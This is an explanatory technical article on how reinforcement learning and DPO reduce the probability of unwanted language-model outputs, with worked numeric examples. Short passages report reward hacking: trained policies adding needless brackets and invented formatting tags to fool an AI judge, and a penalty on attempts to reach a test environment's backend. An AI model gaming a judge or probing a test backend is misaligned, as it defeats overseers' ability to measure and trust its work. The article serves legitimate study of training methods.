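*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes one direct and two indirect ways that training makes an answer less likely. Training lowers an answer's probability directly when the policy samples it and it scores below the baseline. The probability of an answer the policy never samples can still fall, either because other answers become more likely and all the probabilities must sum to one, or because training makes a similar answer less likely and the change carries over.

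How much a mistake recurs depends partly on whether lowering the probability of one wording also lowers the probability of its paraphrases. Suppose the policy answers "Sydney." 40% of the time, "It's Sydney." 30% and "Canberra." 30%, and it samples "Sydney." with an advantage of −1. If the three answers have separate logits, the logit of "Sydney." falls by 0.6 and each of the other two rises by 0.3. "Sydney." then drops to about 21.3%, while "It's Sydney." and "Canberra." each rise to about 39.3%, so half of the probability that "Sydney." lost goes to a paraphrase of the same mistake.

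A language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from the same weights, rather than having a separate logit for each whole answer. In a toy version, the two Sydney answers might share a single weight for naming Sydney, while "Canberra." has its own. The same sample then lowers "Sydney." to 32% and "It's Sydney." to 24%, and "Canberra." rises to 44%. A real policy lies somewhere between the separate-logit and shared-weight cases.

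### One score for many tokens

The reward model returns one score for the whole answer, but the policy generates tokens one at a time. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the simplest training rule applies the answer's advantage equally to each token.

The toy reward model scores any answer naming Sydney at −0.5 and any answer naming Canberra at 0.5. The policy names Sydney 73% of the time, so its average score is −0.23, and the advantages are −0.27 for Sydney and 0.73 for Canberra. When the policy samples "Sydney.", training lowers the logits of the word, the full stop and the end marker, even though only the city is wrong. These tokens have probabilities of 0.73, 0.8 and 0.9, so their logits change by −0.07, −0.05 and −0.03.

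Undeserved penalties cancel out over many samples. Sometimes the policy will write a comma after "Sydney" instead, and that answer also scores −0.5. Lowering the comma's probability raises the full stop's. The full stop loses 0.054 each time it appears, which is 80% of the time, and gains 0.216 the other 20% of the time, so the two effects cancel on average. A token's updates average out to zero wherever the choice of token makes no difference to the score.

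The choice between "Sydney" and "Canberra" does affect the score, so the pushes on that choice add up. One exact step of size 1 lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 73% to about 65%. If some continuations after "Sydney" corrected the mistake and scored higher, training would also make those continuations more common.

How an algorithm combines token losses also affects how strongly it discourages each token of a bad answer. Lambert compares three methods. The first averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so in a batch with one four-token answer and one seven-token answer, each token has a weight of 0.25 in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one. A long bad answer therefore gets a weaker push per token than a short one. The other two methods divide by the total number of tokens in the batch or by a fixed maximum length, and both give every token the same weight.

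### PPO: a learned baseline and a limit on each change

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, adds a value model to the basic rule. The value model is another copy of the network, which predicts the final score from the text so far. Its predictions are a baseline at every token, so training can lower the probability of some tokens in an answer more than others.

For each token, the algorithm computes how much the prediction changed when the policy wrote it:

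$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

*V*ₜ is the value model's prediction before token *t*, and the real score replaces the prediction after the last token. A perfect value model predicts −0.23 before the first word of the Australian answer and −0.5 after "Sydney". The full stop and the end marker don't change the prediction. The blame is therefore −0.27 for "Sydney" and zero for the other two tokens, which leaves no misplaced blame to cancel out over many samples.

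A real value model makes mistakes, so PPO usually blends each token's change with the later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

If λ is 0, only the immediate change counts. If λ is 1, the sum equals the final score minus *V*ₜ. Suppose the value model lowers its prediction only after the full stop, not after "Sydney". With λ at 0, the full stop gets the whole penalty and "Sydney" gets none. With λ at 0.95, the value Huang and colleagues used, "Sydney" gets −0.26. They started the value model as a copy of the reward model and found that after training it worked much like a reward model that scores every token.

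PPO's other addition is a limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Sampling is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on the same answers, and after the first step those answers come from an outdated policy. PPO computes the ratio ρ of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

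The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops once its probability has dropped by a fifth. If "Sydney" started the batch at 0.73, the direct push on it stops when its probability falls below about 0.58, and the next batch starts from the new probability. The probability can still fall further within a batch, because one large step can overshoot the limit and pushes on other tokens can move the same weights. If the token has become more likely despite its negative advantage, the push continues in full.

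The limit often has no effect in language-model training. When developers take only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is exactly 1, so nothing is clipped. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's developers took four steps per batch for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion model, to keep training stable. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing it, if anything, slightly improved the results.

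### RLOO and GRPO: other answers as the baseline

PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) removes the value model. It builds on REINFORCE, the basic rule from 1992, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and using the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each one.

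Suppose the policy writes four answers to the three-answer prompt and gives the best answer twice, the middling one once and the worst once, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and −1. Each answer's advantage is its score minus a baseline, which is the average score of the other three. For the worst answer, the baseline is 0.67, so the advantage is −1.67. The middling answer gets −0.33, and each copy of the best answer gets 1. Because the baseline leaves out the answer's own score, it is independent of that answer, and the gradient estimate is correct on average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

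Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares answers to the same prompt and keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the group's average score, which includes the answer itself, from each answer's score. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. For the same four answers, the average is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.96, and the advantages are 0.78, 0.78, −0.26 and −1.31.

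| Method | Baseline | Credit within an answer | Clips the change per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Often a running average of past scores | Same for every token | No |
| PPO | Value model's prediction at each token | Differs between tokens | Yes |
| RLOO | Average of the other answers to the prompt | Same for every token | No |
| GRPO | Average of the group, then divided by its spread | Same for every token | Yes |

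Without the division, GRPO's advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. The division matters when the scores are close together. If the four answers scored 0.01, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, GRPO would give almost the same advantages as before. This should help when a reward model's scores are too close together for the model to learn quickly, but it also magnifies differences that are only noise, so it can push the probabilities of equally good answers apart.

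Dividing by the standard deviation has a large effect on mistakes that the policy makes nearly every time. If the policy answers "Sydney" 99% of the time and the algorithm samples 16 answers per prompt, all 16 will be "Sydney" in 85% of the groups. Their scores are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the group does not lower the probability of the mistake. When one answer in 16 is "Canberra", its score is 0.94 above the group average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.25 raises this to 3.75. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, gets a weaker signal from such rare successes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how to avoid wasting computation on the uninformative groups by sampling about one and a half times as many groups as needed and discarding those in which all scores are equal.

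### Does the choice of method matter?

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods using the same reward model and had GPT-4 judge the answers against reference answers. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred the answers from RLOO with four samples per prompt 77.9% of the time, those from basic REINFORCE 70.7% and those from PPO 67.6%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 64.1% for RLOO, 55.3% for REINFORCE and 32.0% for PPO.

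The last of these is weaker evidence about PPO in general than it seems. The PPO model's answers on the dialogue data averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that this run went wrong. A version with a value model but with λ set to 1 and no clipping won 52.3%, so a learned baseline alone did not cause the poor result. Zhao and colleagues later found that PPO and RLOO performed about equally well in their experiments. The comparison does support the narrower claim that PPO's extra components are often unnecessary when training starts from a model that already writes well.

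The same study offers some evidence on how much it helps to lower the probability of bad answers directly. It compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several answers and trains the policy to imitate only the highest-scoring one. RAFT lowers the probability of a low-scoring answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of others. RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons with equal numbers of samples, by 0.8 to 9.9 percentage points. RAFT's performance also fell more when the team added random noise to the scores, because noise can put the wrong answer first and RAFT trains only on the top answer. The gap therefore reflects more than RAFT's lack of a direct penalty for low-scoring answers.

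### What developers use now

Recent reports on open models mostly describe variants of GRPO. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt in a single stage covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. The system generates answers continuously while the weights change, rather than strictly alternating between sampling and training. This speeds up training, but more answers come from a slightly outdated policy.

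That has made the ratio between new and old probabilities more important, and two newer methods handle it differently from PPO. GSPO, from the Qwen team, computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token. CISPO, from MiniMax, caps the ratio and uses it only as a weight, so every token still contributes to the update. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs that combine CISPO with GRPO's group average but skip the division by the standard deviation. In its tool-use tasks, the score was mostly the share of criteria that an answer met, but an attempt to reach the test environment's backend scored −0.25. Because the baseline is the group average, the update pushes down the probability of such an attempt whenever the other answers score higher.

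Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, checked which methods public training software includes, and found that all seven packages he tracked offer GSPO and six offer CISPO. Because developers may not use every available method, he also read technical reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. According to the reports, six of the models used at least one of the 13 recent methods he counted as widely available, most often a loss that gives every token equal weight. OpenAI's report on its open-weight model gpt-oss did not include these details.

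Training on human preferences often remains a separate stage with its own reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia ran reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, then used RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), it ran RLHF first, then several rounds of GRPO on tasks that involve using software tools.

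## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

The training step described so far optimises only the average score. If one answer scores highest, a policy that maximises the average score will give that answer every time. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, this would happen even if the reward model matched human preferences perfectly.

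Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each answer's current probability with its starting probability and averages over the policy's own answers:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training then maximises the average score minus β times this distance. For a single sampled answer, this means replacing its score with

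$$r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the starting model loses 0.07 points, and one that has become a tenth as likely gains 0.23. The penalty lowers the scores of answers that have become more likely and raises the scores of those that have become less likely, including bad ones.

### Why developers added it

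Ziegler and colleagues asked their raters to judge only how positive or vivid a text was, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and trained a model to score highly on an automatic classifier of positive reviews, it wrote repetitive nonsense such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single answer. They also wrote that it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

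The penalty preserves fluency but does not make the answers good. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favoured the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The team had instructed raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The team noticed only after training had finished.

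### The ideal result

The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from answer *B* to answer *A*. The objective then changes at a rate equal to *A*'s penalised score minus *B*'s. If the difference is positive, the move helps, and if it is negative, the reverse move helps. At the best policy no move helps, so every answer must have the same penalised score, *c*:

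$$r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} = c$$

Solving for the new probability gives the starting probability times *e* raised to *r*/β, times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor only has to make the probabilities add up to one, so it equals 1/*Z*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

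*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that there is only one best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the scores as the evidence.

In the three-answer example, the starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 1, 0 and −1. With β at 1, the products are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. Dividing each product by their total, 1.733, gives the second row of the table.

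| | Best (score 1) | Middling (score 0) | Worst (score −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ideal result, β = 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Ideal result, β = 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Ideal result, β = 0.25 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.00013 |

At β = 1, every answer has a penalised score of 0.55. The worst answer scores −1 but gets a bonus of 1.55 because it is 4.7 times rarer than in the starting model. Since the penalised scores are equal, every advantage is zero and training no longer lowers the probability of any answer.

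### The odds rule

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B \mid x)} \times e^{\,(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

The starting model's odds of giving the best answer rather than the worst are 2.5 to 1. Their scores are 2 apart, so at β = 1 the odds grow by a factor of *e*², or 7.4, to about 18 to 1. At β = 0.25 the factor is *e*⁸, and the odds reach about 7,450 to 1.

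In the Bradley–Terry model, *e* raised to the score gap is the odds that a person prefers *A* to *B*. Under the rule, ideal training with β at 1 therefore multiplies the starting model's odds of producing *A* rather than *B* by these preference odds. If seven out of ten people prefer *A*, the factor is 7/3. At β = 0.1 it is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, so a moderate majority preference almost eliminates the other answer.

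Only the ratio of the score gap to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. This makes it hard to compare values of β between projects whose scores have different ranges.

Two answers with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. This helps preserve variety, because a model asked for a colour of the rainbow would still give both red and green as answers. Similarly, the probabilities of "Sydney." and "It's Sydney." fall by the same factor if the reward model scores them equally, so one wording of the mistake does not replace the other.

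A low-rated answer's probability falls exponentially as its score gap grows, but it never reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That guarantee is weak in practice, since the last row of the table satisfies it even though one answer appears 99% of the time. The worst answer in that row still appears about once in 7,500 attempts.

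### Answers that start out very likely or very unlikely

A bad answer is much harder to remove if the starting model already gives it often. The toy scores of −0.5 for Sydney and 0.5 for Canberra differ by 1. If the starting model says "Sydney" 73% of the time, the ideal result is to say it about 50% of the time at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.25. If the starting model says it 99% of the time, the same settings leave it at 97% and 64%, and even β = 0.1 leaves it at 0.45%. A good answer that was already common has little room to rise, so from 99% it can become only about 1% more likely.

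By the same arithmetic, the penalty limits the effect of errors in the reward model. Suppose the model wrongly scores a string of gibberish 5 points above the sensible answers, and the starting model would write that string once in 10²⁰ attempts. At β = 1, the ideal policy raises the odds of the string by a factor of only about 150. At β = 0.1, the factor is *e*⁵⁰, and the ideal policy writes the gibberish about 98% of the time. The protection therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as on β.

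*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that β is hard to interpret because the value needed to reach a given success rate depends on the starting model. When a check marks answers as right (1) or wrong (0), a developer who wants 90% right answers would need a β of 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate and calculating β from it.

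### Why real training does not reach the ideal

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues knew the reward function, so they could check how close the trained policy came to the ideal one. They estimated the ideal policy's average reward by sampling many texts from the starting model and weighting each by *e* raised to *r*/β. After two million training samples, the policy was still well short of the ideal, though further training closed most of the gap.

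Limited sampling slows progress most for rare answers. Once the worst answer's probability has fallen to 0.00013, it would almost never be sampled during training, so nothing would lower its probability directly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that developers rarely train until the policy stops changing, so the policy stays near the starting model even without a penalty.

Shared weights are a further obstacle because the policy cannot set each answer's probability separately. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. He restricted the trained model to use only the previous symbol, so it could not match the last symbol to the first in general, but it could succeed by writing the same symbol three times.

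For small β, the ideal policy would spread almost all its probability over the nine valid sequences in their original proportions. The trained model instead put 97% on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. Lowering β made valid answers more frequent but less varied. Real language models can look back at the whole text, so they don't have the toy model's restricted view of earlier symbols. But when Dymetman let the toy model see both earlier symbols, training still collapsed at small β because the early push towards valid sequences was so strong.

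### Setting β

Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments they instead chose a target distance and automatically adjusted β by at most 2% per step to reach it. The targets were 6 for vivid writing and 10 for positive writing. A distance of 6 means the policy's texts are typically about 400 times more likely under the policy than under the starting model.

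Values of β in recent work on reasoning are much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. With scores of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds rule would then multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by *e*¹⁰⁰⁰, so the ideal policy would almost never give a wrong answer. A penalty this small can matter only by changing the path that training takes, which it sometimes does. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this.

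### Estimating the penalty

The KL divergence is estimated during training using the sampled tokens. The two common estimators use *q*, the ratio of a token's probability under the starting model to its probability under the current model. K1 is −log *q*, and K3 is *q* − 1 − log *q*.

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the starting model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, and K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.144, the true KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less.

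Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. According to Lambert, other versions exist. The choice changes what training optimises. An estimate in the reward only affects how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the sampled tokens, while an estimate in the loss has its own gradient, which the algorithm follows directly.

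*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations on mathematics problems with automatic checks, using models with seven and eight billion parameters.

| Estimator and place | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, it averages to zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
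| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise without penalising the model for moving away from the starting model. Putting K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, is stable but penalises a different quantity, the KL divergence at each token with the two models' roles reversed. Putting K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. The experiments did not include reward models trained on human ratings.

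### Training without the penalty

Many developers now drop the penalty when software can check the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among them, while the team behind Kimi kept it for stability. Their own experiments help explain why the source of the scores matters. They trained small Qwen models with three kinds of score:

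| Source of the scores | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (3B policy), % of answers preferred to a reference | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| AI judge (1.5B policy), % of maths answers right | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Automatic check (1.5B policy), % of maths answers right | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

With an automatic check, the penalty made almost no difference to this model, but it lowered a smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. With an AI judge, training without the penalty ruined the model. The team saw policies add needless brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge. The preference results are closest to ordinary RLHF, although GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

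The team's alternative, gradient regularization, penalises the policy when small changes to its weights would steeply change its average score. This is based on the idea that a reward model's errors often appear as sharp peaks. The method would not help with an error that covers a broad, flat region.

The team also tested resetting, which periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current policy. In the ideal case, each reset multiplies in another factor of *e* raised to *r*/β, so four rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one at β = 0.25. For a one-billion-parameter summarising model, resetting worked better than any fixed β they tried. It raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62% to 78%. Resetting brought no gain for one of the four models tested.

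Other results on reasoning tasks vary. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that dropping the penalty from GRPO raised average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. In *APO* (2025), a model that also handles images learned reasoning faster without the penalty, but later got worse and did less well on general tests. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially reduced accuracy. One explanation for some of this disagreement, from *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), is that staying close to the starting model preserves useful variety if that model is already capable, but holds back learning if it is weak.

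Even a strong penalty may not preserve variety. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a mathematics model from its best point, just before its test results began to fall, with a penalty for moving away from that point. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a β of 1 stopped both the decline and any improvement.

They trace the problem to the direction of the KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers and so is barely affected by the ones it has stopped giving. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives only the best answer has a KL divergence of just log(1/0.5), or 0.69. If the two models' roles were reversed, the divergence would be infinite.

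## Training on preferred and rejected answers without a reward model

The formula for the best policy under any set of scores can be rearranged to give the scores under which a particular policy would be best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train the policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Like RLHF, DPO makes rejected answers less likely to recur.

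### From the ideal policy to a loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so *Z*, which is the same for all answers to one prompt, cancels. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the difference is

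$$\Delta = \beta \log\frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

This is the reward model's loss, with the policy itself supplying the score difference.

Suppose the starting model answers "Sydney" 73% of the time and "Canberra" 27%, a rater prefers "Canberra", and β is 1. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Once training brings both answers to 50%, the logarithm is 0.62 for "Canberra" and −0.38 for "Sydney". Δ is then about 1, the policy implies that 73% of people prefer "Canberra", and the loss is 0.31. With β at 0.1, the same policy has a Δ of 0.1 and a loss of 0.64, so training must change the policy much more to reach a loss of 0.31.

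The gradient shows what each step does:

$$\nabla \text{loss} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(l \mid x)\big]$$

Training pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down equally strongly. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales both pushes, as it does in reward-model training. At β = 1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 in the 50% case. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this factor.

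Most datasets have only one preference label for each pair, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, and the pressure to lower the rejected answer's probability weakens but never reverses.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it does not require the preferred answer to become more likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) illustrates this with three answers that have starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, only two of which appear in the training pair. The table applies those probabilities to three Australian cities and compares two policies that training might reach.

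| | Sydney (rejected) | Canberra (preferred) | Melbourne (in no pair) | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Policy B has the lowest loss, yet it names the wrong city 91% of the time, compared with 70% for the starting model. It almost never answers "Sydney", but it names another wrong city instead.

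In an extreme case from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the starting model never gives the third answer, but a policy that gives it 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that training could not reach that policy, because an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Both points hold, since the loss allows policies that gradual training may never reach. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, DPO did raise the probability of one answer missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

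A DPO step can lower the probability of the preferred answer because answers share weights. If every answer had its own logit, the step would always raise that probability. To compute a word's logit, the model multiplies each of its internal numbers by one of the word's own values and adds the results. In a toy model with one number for denial and one for emphasis, "No" has the values 1 and 0, "Never" has 1.2 and 1, and "Yes" has −1 and 0.

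Training the toy model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the two numbers in the direction of the difference between the words' vectors, (−0.2, −1). Each step of that size lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.2.

| Units of movement | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
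| 5 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.90 |

At first, "No" gains most of the probability that "Never" loses. Once "Never" has almost none left, training moves probability from "No" to "Yes". With β at 0.1, Δ is only 0.52 after five units, and the push is still three-quarters as strong as at the start. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports the same sequence in its experiments. The preferred answers became more likely early on and less likely later, while probability moved to answers not in the data.

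### When the probability goes to a worse answer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of preferred answers during training. They tested for it with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model answers in one token. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers, and averaged the results over ten runs.

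The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 for every model and pair of tokens. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings such as "yes" gained probability. Training the one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". That is worse than the rejected answer, "Never", which at least had the right meaning.

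The team then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as preferred. When both answers were refusals, as happened for more than 70% of the requests, a reward model chose between them. Using DPO to train the models to prefer one refusal over another made both comply more often. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new requests.

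Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs that look alike inside the model. Their measure uses the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. With *H*⁺ for the sum of these lists over the preferred answer and *H*⁻ for the sum over the rejected one, it is

$$\text{similarity} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity, and the most similar pairs always produced the largest fall in the probability of the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this fall. When the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, adjusted for length, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answers also prevented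 the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

General chat training with DPO usually improves models, so much of the displacement it causes must be harmless. Im and colleagues suggest this is because most of the fall in an answer's probability comes from a few tokens. In their DPO runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the token whose probability fell most in an answer typically became about 20,000 times less likely, while most tokens changed by a factor of 12 or less. An answer's total probability can collapse because of one unusual word while the model keeps writing similar answers without it.

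### The push down, the pull up and proposed corrections

Ma and colleagues argue that DPO pushes rejected answers down harder than it pulls preferred ones up. They compare how steeply the loss changes with each answer's probability. The ratio of the preferred answer's slope to the rejected one's is π(*l*)/π(*w*), where *w* is the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one. In an example from *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the preferred answer's slope is a fifth of the rejected one's.

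This imbalance depends on the unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues point out that the two pushes are equal when measured in log-probability. When measured in probability, the imbalance reverses. If each answer has its own logit, raising the preferred answer's logit by 0.1 and lowering the rejected answer's by 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the preferred answer's probability and subtracts only 0.002 from the rejected answer's. So the slopes alone do not show that DPO mainly teaches a model what to avoid.

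The proposed corrections change different parts of the loss:

- Balanced-DPO, from Ma and colleagues, gives more weight to whichever answer in the pair is more likely. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the weights are 0.63 and 0.37.
- AdaDPO, from Chen and colleagues, multiplies the preferred answer's β by the ratio of the two answers' changes since the start of training, with a cap of 2.
- N-DPO, from Im and colleagues, adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers, adjusted for length, moves away from its starting value. It would penalise policy B in the table of cities.
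- SquaredPO, from Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, divides β by the answer's probability relative to the starting model. If a preferred answer becomes ten times rarer, its β becomes ten times larger, which strengthens the pull back.

| Correction | Measure | DPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced-DPO | Safety rate on the SafeRLHF data | 68.2% | 86.2% |
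| AdaDPO | Wins against GPT-4's answers, best of 16 settings | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| N-DPO | Wins against GPT-4's answers | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| SquaredPO | Summaries that beat the starting model's, after four passes | 34.7% | 51.0% |

AI judges or scoring models produced all these figures. Balanced-DPO's gain is the largest, but it is weak evidence that imbalance was the cause. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same method raised the safety rate only from 78.3% to 81.9%. A simpler balancing method that did best in Ma and colleagues' simulation trained unstably and reached only 67.6% on SafeRLHF. AdaDPO scored slightly below DPO on a harder benchmark, though the difference was within the margin of error.

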